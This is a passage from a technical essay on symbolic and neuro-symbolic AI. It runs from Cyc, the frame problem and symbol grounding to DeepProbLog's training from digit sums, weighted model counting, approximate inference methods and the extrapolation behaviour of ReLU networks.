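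Nearly four decades later, Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, put the total at 2,000 person-years and tens of millions of hand-written assertions. (This is the same Gary Marcus who had criticised neural networks in 1998.) This total and the earlier estimate do not measure quite the same work, but the difference is still large. One reason is how much a reader takes for granted. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse. If "head" becomes "roof", "its" refers to the barn. To capture this, Cyc's staff had to enter facts such as that animals have heads, that barns have roofs and not heads, and that a horse has only one head and keeps it for life. Good generalisations saved an enormous amount of work. A single rule about the biological classification of species replaced around a hundred million separate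 statements, such as that a moose is not a mouse.

In *Cyc*, an essay written as an obituary for the project, Liu concludes that it shows no evidence of general intelligence. Cyc did find some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how it flagged a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit together know each other. Despite Cyc's common-sense knowledge, the company behind it still had to interview experts for each new client.

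Some evidence suggests that good tools can ease the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. With a method called ripple-down rules, an expert who sees a wrong conclusion adds an exception to the rule that caused it. The exception applies only where that rule would have applied, so it cannot disturb the rest of the system. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) analysed years of activity logs from a company that sells such systems, and found that experts kept adding rules very quickly regardless of the rule base's size or age. This suggests that much of XCON's trouble came from interactions between rules. The method does not reduce the amount of knowledge that Cyc needed.

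### Exceptions and the frame problem

A logic program can state that birds fly in one line:

```
flies(X) :- bird(X).
```

If Tweety is a bird, the program concludes that Tweety flies, which is wrong if Tweety is a penguin. The usual repair leaves room for exceptions:

```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not abnormal(X).
abnormal(X) :- penguin(X).
abnormal(X) :- ostrich(X).
```

Here `not` means that the program cannot derive the statement. People can now add exceptions without touching the first rule, but they still have to think of each one: chicks, birds with a broken wing, birds covered in oil, frozen chickens. The program also still concludes that Tweety flies if nobody has entered that Tweety is a penguin. Almost every everyday rule has this problem. Lenat and Marcus give the example that every person has a mother who is an older person. Even this rule must have an exception, or there would have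 been infinitely many people.

When a case falls outside what the rule writers foresaw, the program may give a bad answer with no warning. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, calls such systems brittle, meaning that they are hard to extend and usually do not recognise their own limits. His example is a patient with cholera. MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of the diarrhoea long before that. MYCIN had symbols for bacteria, symptoms and drugs, but none for illness or death. For bacteria missing from its rules, it printed "unrecognized response", so that failure was visible. Within its intended scope, MYCIN scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists in bacterial diseases. Nobody put it into routine use, and some of the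 experts McCarthy asked said this was because it could not recognise its own limits.

Rules about actions also run into the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Suppose a robot's program has a rule that after the robot moves a block to the table, the block is on the table. The program cannot infer that the block is still the same colour, because no rule states that moving a block leaves its colour unchanged. The programmer could add that rule, but would need a similar one for every property that each action does not affect. With 50 actions and 100 properties, that is up to 5,000 extra rules.

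The obvious shortcut, a general rule that things stay as they are unless something changes them, turned out to be surprisingly hard to state in logic. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott at Yale showed this with an example about a turkey called Fred. Someone loads a gun, waits a moment and shoots at Fred. A program that looks for the history with the fewest changes finds two that are equally good. In one, Fred dies. In the other, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait for no reason, and Fred survives.

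Raymond Reiter published a neat solution in 1991. It has one formula for each property $F$, such as "the gun is loaded":

$$F \text{ after action } a \iff (a \text{ makes } F \text{ true}) \;\lor\; (F \text{ before } a \;\land\; a \text{ does not make } F \text{ false})$$

Waiting does not unload a gun, so the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. A hundred formulas replace 5,000 rules. However, the solution assumes that the programmer has listed everything that can change $F$ and everything that can stop an action from working. McCarthy used the example of crossing a river in a rowboat to show why nobody can finish such a list. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and the right size for each other, and someone can always add another condition. Logicians have a good answer to the frame problem in its original, technical form, but they still cannot list every exception.

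### Connecting symbols to the world

Even a complete set of rules would not connect a system's symbols to the things they stand for. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) compares a symbolic system to a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains one unknown word with other unknown words, so the person never learns what any of them mean. People can decipher ancient scripts only because they already know a language and have experience of the world. Harnad argues that the symbols in a program have meaning only for the people who read them.

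The standard reply, which Harnad attributes to Fodor among others, is that someone only has to connect the symbols to the world in the right way. Harnad answered that picking out the things symbols refer to is nearly the whole problem of cognition, and that plugging cameras into a reasoning program would not solve it. He proposed that a neural network should learn to recognise basic categories such as "horse" and "stripes" from sensory input, and that other symbols could then inherit their meaning from these. If "zebra" means "horse with stripes", someone who knows horses and stripes can recognise a zebra at first sight.

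This is an early design for a neuro-symbolic system, although Harnad did not want a separate symbolic module like the one in the digit adder. Opinions differ on where the problem stands today. According to *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015), the roboticist Luc Steels has published a paper declaring it solved. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad's target was only symbolic AI, but *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that written words are as ungrounded as logical symbols, which would extend the problem to LLMs trained only on text.

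Engineers can leave the question of meaning open, but they still have to deal with errors in perception. MYCIN avoided these errors by relying on a doctor to establish each fact, for example from a laboratory result, and type it in. Its rule about bacteroides required five such facts. If a classifier supplied the facts instead, its errors would compound, as they do when a network reads long numbers. With independent errors and 95 percent accuracy on each fact, the classifier would get all the facts right for a conclusion that needs ten of them only about 60 percent of the time. To get all ten right 90 percent of the time, it would need about 99 percent accuracy on each. These estimates are a little pessimistic when the errors have a common cause, such as one blurred image, because they then tend to occur together.

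A plain logic program hides these errors because it treats a fact that the classifier found 51 percent likely the same as one it found 99.9 percent likely. MYCIN's certainty ratings were an early attempt to do better, though they were not probabilities. In a probabilistic logic program, each uncertain fact has a probability, and the program adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of facts from which the conclusion follows. Suppose an alarm rings if there is smoke or heat, the probability of smoke is 0.8, that of heat is 0.5, and the two are independent. The probability of smoke and heat together is 0.4, of smoke alone 0.4 and of heat alone 0.1, so the alarm rings with probability 0.9. A conclusion that requires ten independent facts, each 95 percent likely, now comes with a probability of 0.60 instead of a plain "yes", although the classifier is no more accurate. The drawback is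 that the number of combinations doubles with every uncertain fact.

### The cost of search

The same doubling affects solvers. With 60 yes/no variables there are $2^{60}$ possible combinations, or about $10^{18}$. A computer that checked a billion combinations per second would need about 36.5 years to try them all, and one more variable would double that to 73.

Modern solvers can rule out many combinations at once. Suppose three of the constraints on 60 variables are "A or B", "if A then C" and "not both A and C". If a solver guesses that A is true, the second constraint makes C true, which violates the third. A must therefore be false, whatever the other 59 variables are, so the solver has ruled out half of the $10^{18}$ combinations in two steps. The first constraint then makes B true. Solvers also record the reason for each dead end as a new constraint, so they do not reach it again.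 Practical problems, such as checking a circuit design, tend to have many tight constraints like these, so each guess settles many other values. This is how some solvers handle the millions of variables that Marra and colleagues mention.

The number of variables is thus a poor guide to difficulty, and some small problems are very hard. For example, the question of whether 11 pigeons can fit into 10 holes, with no more than one in each, can be written with only 110 yes/no variables, one for each pairing of pigeon and hole. Counting shows that the answer is no. But the standard solvers combine constraints by a logical step called resolution, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the number of resolution steps needed grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. Solvers with built-in rules for counting can solve the problem easily.

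More expressive languages make search harder still. Cyc's designers wanted to represent anything that people say, including statements about what one person believes another person wants, which requires a very expressive logic. Lenat and Marcus estimate that a single step of reasoning from everything in Cyc could generate tens of billions of new conclusions. Cyc had a general theorem prover, a program that could in principle work on any question in its language. Lenat reports in a footnote that more than a million queries in a row had reached it as a last resort and timed out. His team turned it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster.

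Cyc instead relies on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners. One of them stores all chains of locations in advance, so Cyc can check whether Austin is in the Milky Way with a single lookup. With these reasoners, Cyc often builds hundred-step arguments within seconds. But when it was too slow for a new application, the team had to ask human experts how they avoided the long chain of reasoning. The team then often wrote another reasoner, so speeding up search still depended on getting knowledge out of experts.

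### Rules that people do not write by hand

Programs can also learn rules from examples. The best-developed method is inductive logic programming, which takes known facts, examples of a relation and counterexamples, and searches for rules that cover the examples and none of the counterexamples. Suppose the facts are that Ann is a parent of Bob and Bob is a parent of Carl. The example is that Ann is a grandparent of Carl, and the counterexamples are that Ann is a grandparent of Bob and Bob of Carl. The program might start with a rule that is too general:

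```
grandparent(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z).
```

This makes Ann a grandparent of everyone, including Bob. The program then tries adding conditions until it finds one that excludes the counterexamples:

```
grandparent(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y).
```

The result is readable, works for any family, and took only three labelled cases. But the number of candidate rules grows very quickly with their length, which brings back the search problem. A single mislabelled example can make the correct rule look wrong, unless the program tolerates some errors. The program also needs its facts in symbolic form, and someone has to choose the symbols. MYCIN's builders had already noted that learning from hospital records could let them skip the hardest stage of their work only if the records' vocabulary was good enough.

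Symbolic methods can learn from raw pixels, but less well than neural networks. *Taxonomic Networks* (Wang, Haarer and colleagues, 2025) compares a tree of concepts built by a symbolic learning method with a neural network of the same structure. Both classified about 96 percent of handwritten digits correctly. On small colour photographs of objects such as animals and vehicles, the symbolic version got 33.7 percent right and the neural one 38.0 percent, while ordinary image networks exceed 90 percent. Learning the concepts automatically removed the need for hand-written rules, but recognising objects in photographs remained difficult.

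LLMs can reduce the labour of writing rules more directly. In seconds, they can turn a paragraph of a medical textbook into rules like MYCIN's, or list the assumptions behind a sentence about a horse and a barn. Their record is easiest to judge in mathematics. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof, a system that writes proofs in Lean, on millions of problems that an LLM had translated from ordinary language into Lean. Mistranslations did little harm, because AlphaProof could still practise on the resulting problems. But for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the exact meaning mattered, people translated the problems by hand. LLMs have improved a lot since then, so they presumably need less help now.

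A proof checker cannot catch this kind of mistake, because it checks only whether the proof matches the formal statement. In Lean, for example, dividing 7 by 2 as whole numbers gives 3, because the division drops the remainder. An LLM that uses this division to translate "half of n" has written a valid formula with the wrong meaning. Rules about medicine or everyday life are harder to check, because they have no proofs, and someone has to judge each rule or test it on cases. An LLM therefore saves more time in the part of MYCIN's cycle where people explain and type in rules than in the part where they find out whether the rules are right.

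Suppose an LLM had written 25 million assertions for Cyc and a person needed one minute to check each. The checking would take about 200 person-years, a tenth of the labour that went into Cyc. Checking only a sample would take less time but leave errors in. If 1 percent of the rules were wrong, an argument that used a hundred different rules would include at least one wrong one about 63 percent of the time. Lenat and Marcus suggest using LLMs and logic to check each other. They propose that people be suspicious when an LLM predicts something that no logical argument supports, or when a logical system derives something that hardly ever occurs in human writing.

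## How a neural network and a logic program are trained together

The easiest way to combine a neural network that reads digits with an addition rule is to train the network on labelled digits and attach the rule afterwards. But often nobody has labelled the digits. An archive of handwritten bills, for example, might list only the total of each bill. The network then has to learn to read the digits with only the totals as labels, and the addition rule is the only link between the digits and the totals.

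### Six patterns of combination

Training a network through a rule is one of several ways to combine neural and symbolic parts. The computer scientist Henry Kautz described six such patterns in a 2020 lecture, and researchers still use his classification. Several of the examples below come from *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by Yang, Shao and colleagues.

| Pattern | How the parts fit together | Example |
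|---|---|---|
| 1 | Symbols go in and symbols come out, and a network does everything in between | An LLM that translates a sentence |
| 2 | A symbolic program is in charge and calls a network | AlphaGo, which searches through Go moves and uses networks to judge them |
| 3 | A network turns raw input into symbols, and a symbolic program reasons with them | NS-CL, which answers questions about pictures |
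| 4 | A symbolic program produces training data for a network | LoGiPT, an LLM trained to imitate the steps of logic solvers |
| 5 | Rules shape the network's structure or its training objective | Logic Tensor Networks |
| 6 | A network is in charge and calls a symbolic program | An LLM that writes code and runs it |

DeepProbLog, a language developed by Manhaeve and colleagues, is an especially tightly integrated example of the third pattern. The network passes symbols to the logic program, which passes corrections back.

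### Learning digits from their sums

DeepProbLog replaces typed-in facts such as `digit(a, 3)` with a neural predicate, a logical statement whose probability comes from a neural network:

```
nn(m_digit, X, [0,...,9]) :: digit(X,0); ... ; digit(X,9).
addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, N), digit(Y, M), Z is N + M.
```

The first line means that the network `m_digit` takes image `X` as input and assigns the ten possible facts probabilities that sum to 1. The second line is the same addition rule as before.

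Suppose a training example consists of images A and B and the total 3. Partway through training, the network gives A a probability of 0.7 of being a 1 and 0.3 of being a 2. For B, it gives 0.4 to 1 and 0.6 to 2. That leaves four possible readings:

| A | B | Probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 4 |

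Two readings give the correct sum, 3, so its probability is $P = 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54$. The loss is $-\ln 0.54 \approx 0.62$.

Write $a_1$ for the probability that A is a 1, and so on. Then $P = a_1 b_2 + a_2 b_1$, and the gradients of the loss $L = -\ln P$ are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_1} = -\frac{b_2}{P} = -1.11 \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_2} = -\frac{b_1}{P} = -0.74$$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_1} = -\frac{a_2}{P} = -0.56 \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_2} = -\frac{a_1}{P} = -1.30$$

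All four are negative, so raising any of these probabilities would lower the loss. They cannot all rise, because the probabilities for one image add up to 1. The softmax function, which turns the network's scores into probabilities, resolves this. For the score $s_k$ of digit $k$ on image A, the gradient works out as

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = a_k - q_k$$

where $q_k$ is the share of $P$ that comes from readings in which A is $k$. For A being a 1, that share is 0.42/0.54, or 0.78. The network gave this reading only 0.7, so training raises the score for "1" and lowers the score for "2". For B, the share for "2" is also 0.78 and the network gave it 0.6, so the correction is larger. If the scores moved by exactly one gradient, A's probability of being a 1 would rise to 0.73, B's probability of being a 2 to 0.68, and $P$ to 0.58.

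If someone had labelled image A directly, the gradient would have the same form, with $q_k$ replaced by 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. The rule therefore converts the total into a soft label for each digit. Seibt, De Raedt and Marra (2026) prove in *EM-NeSy* that, for probabilistic systems of this kind in general, training through the logic program gives the same gradient as ordinary training on the labels that the program infers.

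At the start of training, the network gives each digit a probability of about 0.1. A total of 0 is only possible if both images are zeros, so that pair is as informative as two labelled digits. A total of 3 narrows each image down to 0, 1, 2 or 3, each with a probability of about a quarter. A total of 9 fits all ten digits equally well, so $q_k$ equals $a_k$, the gradient is zero, and the pair has no effect yet. Once the network recognises zeros, it can pick out the zero in a pair that totals 1, which identifies the other image as a 1. Learning can spread this way from the lowest totals up and from the highest totals down.

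A network that gets every total right cannot be consistently misreading digits, for example by swapping 4 and 6. Suppose it always reads the digit $d$ as $f(d)$. Two images of the same digit then give $f(d) + f(d) = d + d$, so $f(d) = d$. With many other rules, a network can get the right answers while misreading the symbols, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

The method works well in practice. *CTSketch* (Choi, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2025) compared six systems that learn from totals alone. Five got about 97 to 98 percent of single-digit sums right, which requires reading about 99 percent of digits correctly. Networks trained on labelled digits read them about as accurately.

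DeepProbLog can also learn probabilities inside the logic program. Manhaeve and colleagues tested this on a game with a coin and two urns of coloured balls. A player draws a ball from each urn and wins if the colours match, or if the coin lands on heads and at least one ball is red. Each training example contained an image of the coin, the colours of the balls as numbers, and whether the player had won. After 256 examples, the system recognised the coins and colours correctly and had learned how often the coin lands on heads and how the colours are distributed in each urn.

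Multiplying 0.7 by 0.6 treats the readings of A and B as independent. Marra and colleagues consider it a misconception that neuro-symbolic systems must assume independence. DeepProbLog can express dependent facts by giving them a common cause, and other systems model the dependence directly.

### Weighted model counting and a formal definition

The calculation of 0.54 is an example of weighted model counting, which means adding up the probabilities of all the assignments that make a logical formula true. (Logicians call such an assignment a model of the formula.) In symbols,

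$$\mathrm{WMC}(\varphi) = \sum_{\omega \,\models\, \varphi} \; \prod_i p_i(\omega_i)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the formula, and $\omega$ is an assignment that gives a value to every variable. The expression $\omega \models \varphi$ means that $\omega$ makes $\varphi$ true, and $p_i(\omega_i)$ is the probability of the value that $\omega$ gives to variable $i$. If every weight were 1, the result would be the number of solutions.

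De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, generalise this to a formal definition of neuro-symbolic inference:

$$F_\theta(\varphi) = \int_\Omega l(\varphi, \omega)\; b_\theta(\varphi, \omega)\; dm(\omega)$$

The logic function $l$ selects which assignments count toward the integral. The belief function $b_\theta$, usually a neural network with parameters $\theta$, gives each assignment a weight. The integral adds up the products of $l$ and $b_\theta$ over the set $\Omega$ of all assignments, and $m$ is the measure on that set. For the digits, $\Omega$ contains 100 pairs, and $l$ is 1 for pairs that sum to 3 and 0 for the rest. The belief function $b_\theta$ is the product of the two probabilities, and the integral is an ordinary sum that comes to 0.54.

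The integral is needed when a variable is continuous. Suppose a rule applies above 60 degrees, and a network expresses its temperature estimate as a bell curve. The integral is then the area under the curve above 60. The logic function can also take values between 0 and 1, as in fuzzy logic.

De Smet and De Raedt show how 26 existing systems fit the definition. The definition covers only inference, so two systems with the same formula may learn in different ways. The belief function does not have to be neural. Without a network, the definition describes statistical relational AI, an older field that combines logic with probability. De Smet and De Raedt consider only systems that integrate learning with logical reasoning in a principled way, which is a stricter criterion than Kautz's six patterns.

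### Rules that only guide training

Some methods use a rule during training and drop it afterwards. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \lambda \ln \mathrm{WMC}(\varphi)$$

The penalty is small when the network's outputs probably satisfy the rule $\varphi$, and the developer chooses its weight $\lambda$. Consider a network that gives separate yes/no probabilities for "cat", "dog" and "horse", with the rule that exactly one must be true. For the outputs 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the probability of exactly one "yes" is

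$$0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.57$$

and the penalty (before weighting) is 0.56. For 0.95, 0.02 and 0.02, the probability is 0.91 and the penalty only 0.09. The calculation does not involve the correct answer, so unlabelled images can also contribute to training by pushing the network towards a clear decision. In the 2017 experiments, this brought standard networks to or near the best results of the time on three image collections with few labels.

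After training, however, the network runs alone and nothing checks its outputs. It may still give a high probability to both "cat" and "dog" on a new image. Marra and colleagues stress that a penalty makes violations less likely but does not prevent them, since training can accept some violations if that lowers the task loss. One remedy is to apply the rule again when the system is in use. DomiKnowS, one of the three systems that *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* compares, can train with such penalties and then use an optimisation solver to find the best prediction that obeys the constraints. Another remedy is to build the rule into the network's layers, so that it applies both during training and in use.

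Fuzzy logic avoids counting assignments. It gives every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and calculates the truth of a formula directly from the truth of its parts. In one common version, due to the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, the rules are

$$\text{not } A = 1 - a \qquad A \text{ or } B = \min(1,\, a + b) \qquad A \text{ and } B = \max(0,\, a + b - 1)$$

Logic Tensor Networks apply this idea to general rules such as "every cat is an animal". Neural networks estimate the degree to which each object is a cat or an animal, and a kind of average over the objects replaces "every". Training adjusts the networks' weights to make the rules as true as possible. The amount of computation depends on the length of the formula and the number of objects, so it stays small even when there are far too many assignments to count.

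However, a degree of truth is not a probability. De Smet and De Raedt use the rule that a person is happy only after a coffee or a publication. Suppose the person is certainly happy, and the network gives 0.5 each to coffee and publication. In Łukasiewicz logic, the rule is completely true because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so training has nothing left to correct. But if the two values are independent probabilities, the rule fails a quarter of the time, when the person has had neither.

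In the digit example, an untrained network gives each digit a truth of 0.1, so "A is a 1 and B is a 2" has a truth of max(0, 0.1 + 0.1 − 1) = 0. A small change to the weights leaves it at 0, so the gradient is zero and learning cannot start. Using multiplication for "and" solves this. None of these operators guarantees that the trained network will follow the rule, because a rule can have a high average truth across many objects and still fail for some of them.

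DeepProbLog still uses its logic program after training, so only answers that follow from the rules get a nonzero probability. Every sum it outputs is the sum of two digits, although the neural network may have misclassified the digits.

### Training with an ordinary solver

The symbolic part does not have to be differentiable (a function is differentiable if one can calculate how its output changes when its input changes slightly). Many people assume it must be, which Marra and colleagues list among the field's misconceptions. Gradient descent needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights. In the digit example, the logic program only has to give a yes or no for each pair of digits, and $P$ still varies smoothly with the network's probabilities.

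Seibt and colleagues make the separation explicit by alternating between two steps. First, any inference program can be used to compute the soft labels $q_k$ from the network's probabilities and the known answer. The network then trains on these labels as if a person had supplied them, and no gradient passes through the symbolic part. On sums of two 100-digit numbers, this approach was about as accurate as standard training with the same inference method, but training took 8.5 minutes instead of 36 and needed 36 gigabytes of memory instead of 91.

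Abductive learning keeps only one reading of the input. Suppose the known total is 4, but the network's most probable reading of two images is 1 and 2. A logical search revises the reading to fit the total, for example to 2 and 2, and the network trains on the revision as a label. Committing to a single reading can be risky. When Seibt and colleagues tested a version of their own method that kept only the most probable reading, it averaged 33 percent on sums of two four-digit numbers, and its results varied widely between runs. The version with soft labels got 92.5 percent.

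I-MLE, another of these methods, calls a solver repeatedly with slightly altered scores and learns from the differences between the solutions. In one benchmark, the network receives an image of a map from the computer game Warcraft, a solver finds the quickest route across it, and the only label is the correct route. Seibt and colleagues report that I-MLE reached 93 percent accuracy on 30-by-30 maps after almost four hours of training. Their own fastest method took 8 minutes but averaged only 70 percent, with large differences between runs.

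If the solver remains part of the system after training, it still enforces its constraints, so every answer on the Warcraft task is a connected route. The solver finds the best route for the network's estimate of the terrain, so the route can still be wrong if the network misidentifies a swamp. If developers deploy only the network, they lose the guarantee that the route is connected.

### The cost of exact inference

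Two ten-digit numbers consist of 20 digit images, so there are $10^{20}$ possible readings. Checking them at a billion per second would take about 3,200 years, and training repeats the calculation for every example.

Checking a single reading takes one addition, but adding up the probabilities of all the readings that fit is hard. This task, exact weighted model counting, is #P-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows an algorithm for such problems whose running time grows only polynomially with their size, and most experts doubt that one exists. Approximation is also hard in general. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) proves that no polynomial-time method can approximate the gradients with guarantees unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist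 for a large class of problems that most researchers consider intractable.

These results concern the worst case, and addition is much easier. In column-by-column addition, only the carry, which is 0 or 1, passes from one column to the next. A program therefore needs to consider 100 pairs of digits and two possible carries for each column. For ten columns, that is 2,000 combinations instead of $10^{20}$, and the result is still exact. Seibt and colleagues exploit this structure with an algorithm called belief propagation, which made it possible to train on 100-digit numbers. Their system got only about 10 percent of these sums right, but even a network that reads each digit with 99 percent accuracy would read all 200 digits of a sum correctly only 13 percent of the time.

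### Circuits and GPUs

DeepProbLog uses a more general method that turns the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications. For the alarm in the previous section, it replaces the three combinations of smoke and heat with two cases that exclude each other: smoke, and heat without smoke. Their probabilities add up to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, as before. The same circuit works for any probabilities, so DeepProbLog can compile it once and reuse it throughout training. Each number in the circuit is stored with its derivatives, so one pass from the inputs to the result produces both the probability and the gradients.

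Evaluating a circuit takes time proportional to its size, but compiling it is #P-hard, and the circuit can become very large. In *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024), the circuit for adding two numbers has 776 nodes when the numbers have one digit each, 12,660 when they have two and 1,015,867 when they have three.

Many systems evaluate circuits one node at a time on an ordinary processor, while the neural network runs on a graphics processor (GPU), which performs thousands of operations at once. KLay sorts the nodes into layers so that a GPU can compute a whole layer together. On two-digit addition, one pass through the training data took 323 seconds with DeepProbLog and 1.25 seconds with KLay. On a Warcraft circuit with more than a million nodes, KLay took 1.6 milliseconds for a batch of 128 examples, while the neural network took 2.8 milliseconds. In such cases,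 the symbolic part is no longer the bottleneck in training once the circuit has been built.

*Lobster* (Biberstein, Devietti and colleagues, 2025) runs whole logic programs on GPUs. It was on average 5.3 times as fast as Scallop, a similar system that runs on ordinary processors. Total training sped up by a factor of 1.2 to 16, because the neural part already used a GPU and became no faster.

### Approximate inference

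Scallop reduces the computation by keeping only the $k$ most probable ways to derive an answer. In the digit example with $k = 1$, it would keep the reading (1, 2) and estimate $P$ as 0.42 instead of 0.54. The size of the error depends on the probability of the discarded readings, so choosing $k$ does not control it directly.

*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) uses a search that bounds its own error. The search fixes one digit at a time and stops exploring a branch once all of its completions give the right total or none do. Suppose it has covered the readings in which A is a 1, and has found that readings with a combined probability of 0.42 give the total 3 and readings with a combined probability of 0.28 do not. The remaining 0.30 is undecided, so $P$ must lie between 0.42 and 0.72. The search can stop at any time and return such a range, or continue until it has the exact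 value.

Another approach, A-NeSI, trains a second network to predict the result of the count. It takes almost the same time however long the numbers are, but it gives no bound on its error. Valentin and colleagues compared these methods on sums of two numbers. The table shows the reasoning time per training example and the share of test sums that each system got right.

| Method | 2 digits each | 3 digits | 4 digits | 8 digits |
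|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (exact) | 0.48 s, 91% | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| DPNL (exact) | 0.03 s, 91% | 0.48 s, 87% | 6.1 s, 83% | timed out |
| DPNL (stopped early) | 0.006 s, 91% | 0.03 s, 86% | 0.27 s, 83% | 1.9 s, 72% |
| Scallop (top $k$) | 0.02 s, 83% | 0.95 s, 75% | timed out | timed out |
| A-NeSI | 0.02 s, 90% | 0.02 s, 77% | 0.03 s, 66% | 0.03 s, 70% |

Exact DPNL becomes roughly 15 times slower with each extra digit, so it delays the exponential growth but does not remove it. The comparison puts A-NeSI at a disadvantage, since it reached 93 percent accuracy on four-digit numbers in its original paper after much longer training. All the methods trained for longer on eight-digit numbers, and DPNL's accuracy there varied greatly between runs.

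Sampling is the simplest approximation. The program draws random readings according to the network's probabilities, checks each one against the rule, and trains the network to make those that pass more likely. This works when readings often pass. Valentin and colleagues tested it on identifying plant species from three features of a leaf, a task with at most 120 combinations. It reached 79.6 percent accuracy in 7 minutes, compared with 80.8 percent in 10 minutes for exact DPNL. With two ten-digit numbers, at most one in ten billion random readings has the right total, so sampling from an untrained network would almost never find one. Some methods therefore give partial credit, for example for each correct digit of the sum.

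CTSketch breaks the program into small steps. To add 1,024 digits, it adds them in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on for ten rounds. For each step, CTSketch compresses a table of all possible inputs and their outputs. The table for the final addition has 4,609 rows and 4,609 columns, or about 21 million entries. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $i + j$, so two numbers per row and two per column are enough to reproduce the table. When the task was adding two 15-digit numbers, one pass through the training data took 1.7 seconds, compared with 23 seconds for the next fastest method.

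On sums of 1,024 digits, CTSketch got 2.7 percent of the totals right but read 94 percent of the individual digits correctly. Accuracy on totals is misleading here because, with about 65 misread digits per sum, a total is correct only if the errors cancel out exactly. A-NeSI got 1.2 percent of the totals right but read only 18 percent of the digits correctly. Choi and colleagues use the compressed tables only in training. After training, CTSketch takes the most probable digits and runs the exact program once, so it no longer has to do the counting, and its answer follows the rule. The main limitation is that someone has to work out by hand how to split the program into steps.

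Sudoku is harder to split up, because each cell constrains 20 others. In one benchmark, a system must decide whether a grid of handwritten digits is a valid Sudoku, and its only training label is "valid" or "invalid". The check is trivial when the digits are known, but 81 uncertain digits allow $10^{81}$ possible grids. Belief propagation, which had handled 100-digit addition, failed on this task. Valentin and colleagues report that exact DPNL timed out. With early stopping and a digit reader trained in advance, DPNL classified 75.7 percent of the grids correctly, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. A-NeSI reached 72.3 percent with the same kind of reader.

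## Generalising beyond the training data

The systems in the previous section were mostly tested on problems like those in their training data. Out-of-distribution generalisation is harder. An input can contain larger values than any in the training data, be longer than any training input, or mention people or objects that did not appear in training. Neural networks fail differently in each case.

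### Larger values

Many networks contain rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their total when it is positive and 0 otherwise. A network of ReLUs computes a function made of straight pieces joined at breakpoints.

Suppose such a network learns $f(x) = x^2$ from examples between 0 and 4. Inside that range, it can follow the curve closely with many short pieces. Beyond 4 no example gives it a reason to bend again, so the last piece continues for ever. If that piece has the slope of the curve at 4, which is 8, the prediction is

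$$16 + 8(x - 4)$$

At $x = 10$ this gives 64 instead of 100, and at $x = 100$ it gives 784 instead of 10,000. More examples between 0 and 4 do not solve this. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted $x^2$ on a similar range with networks of 12 ReLUs. Going from 5 examples to 150 cut the error inside the range to about an eighth, mainly by putting the breakpoints in better places. Each network could still have at most 12 breakpoints.

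Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a general version of this. Take any direction $v$ from the origin and any distance $h > 0$. Then

$$f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv) \;\to\; \beta_v\, h \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

where $\beta_v$ is a constant that depends on the direction and the training data. Far from the origin, the output therefore changes at a constant rate, and the deviation from that rate shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. The proof covers only ReLU networks with two layers and a squared loss, in an idealised setting where the network is infinitely wide and the training steps are infinitely small. But in experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the predictions became almost perfectly straight just outside the training data.

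Xu and colleagues also proved that these networks learn a linear function correctly everywhere if the training examples cover every direction from the origin. When some input features were always positive in training, the networks extrapolated badly even on linear functions.

Networks with other kinds of units fail differently. Rocha and colleagues found that a network of sigmoid units (the kind in the digit reader at the start) that had learned $x^2$ flattened out at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. They also cite research in which networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images, drifted towards a single constant answer as the inputs became less familiar. The prediction that outputs will continue in straight lines forever therefore applies mainly to networks that output unbounded numbers.

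A person can sometimes avoid the problem by changing how the network receives its input. If it gets $\ln x$ and has to predict $\ln y$, the task becomes linear, because $\ln x^2 = 2 \ln x$. At $x = 10$ the network should output 4.605, and the exponential of that is 100. Xu and colleagues use the same idea for finding the shortest path through a network of roads. The standard algorithm repeatedly computes

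$$d(v) = \min_u \big[\, d(u) + w(u, v) \,\big]$$

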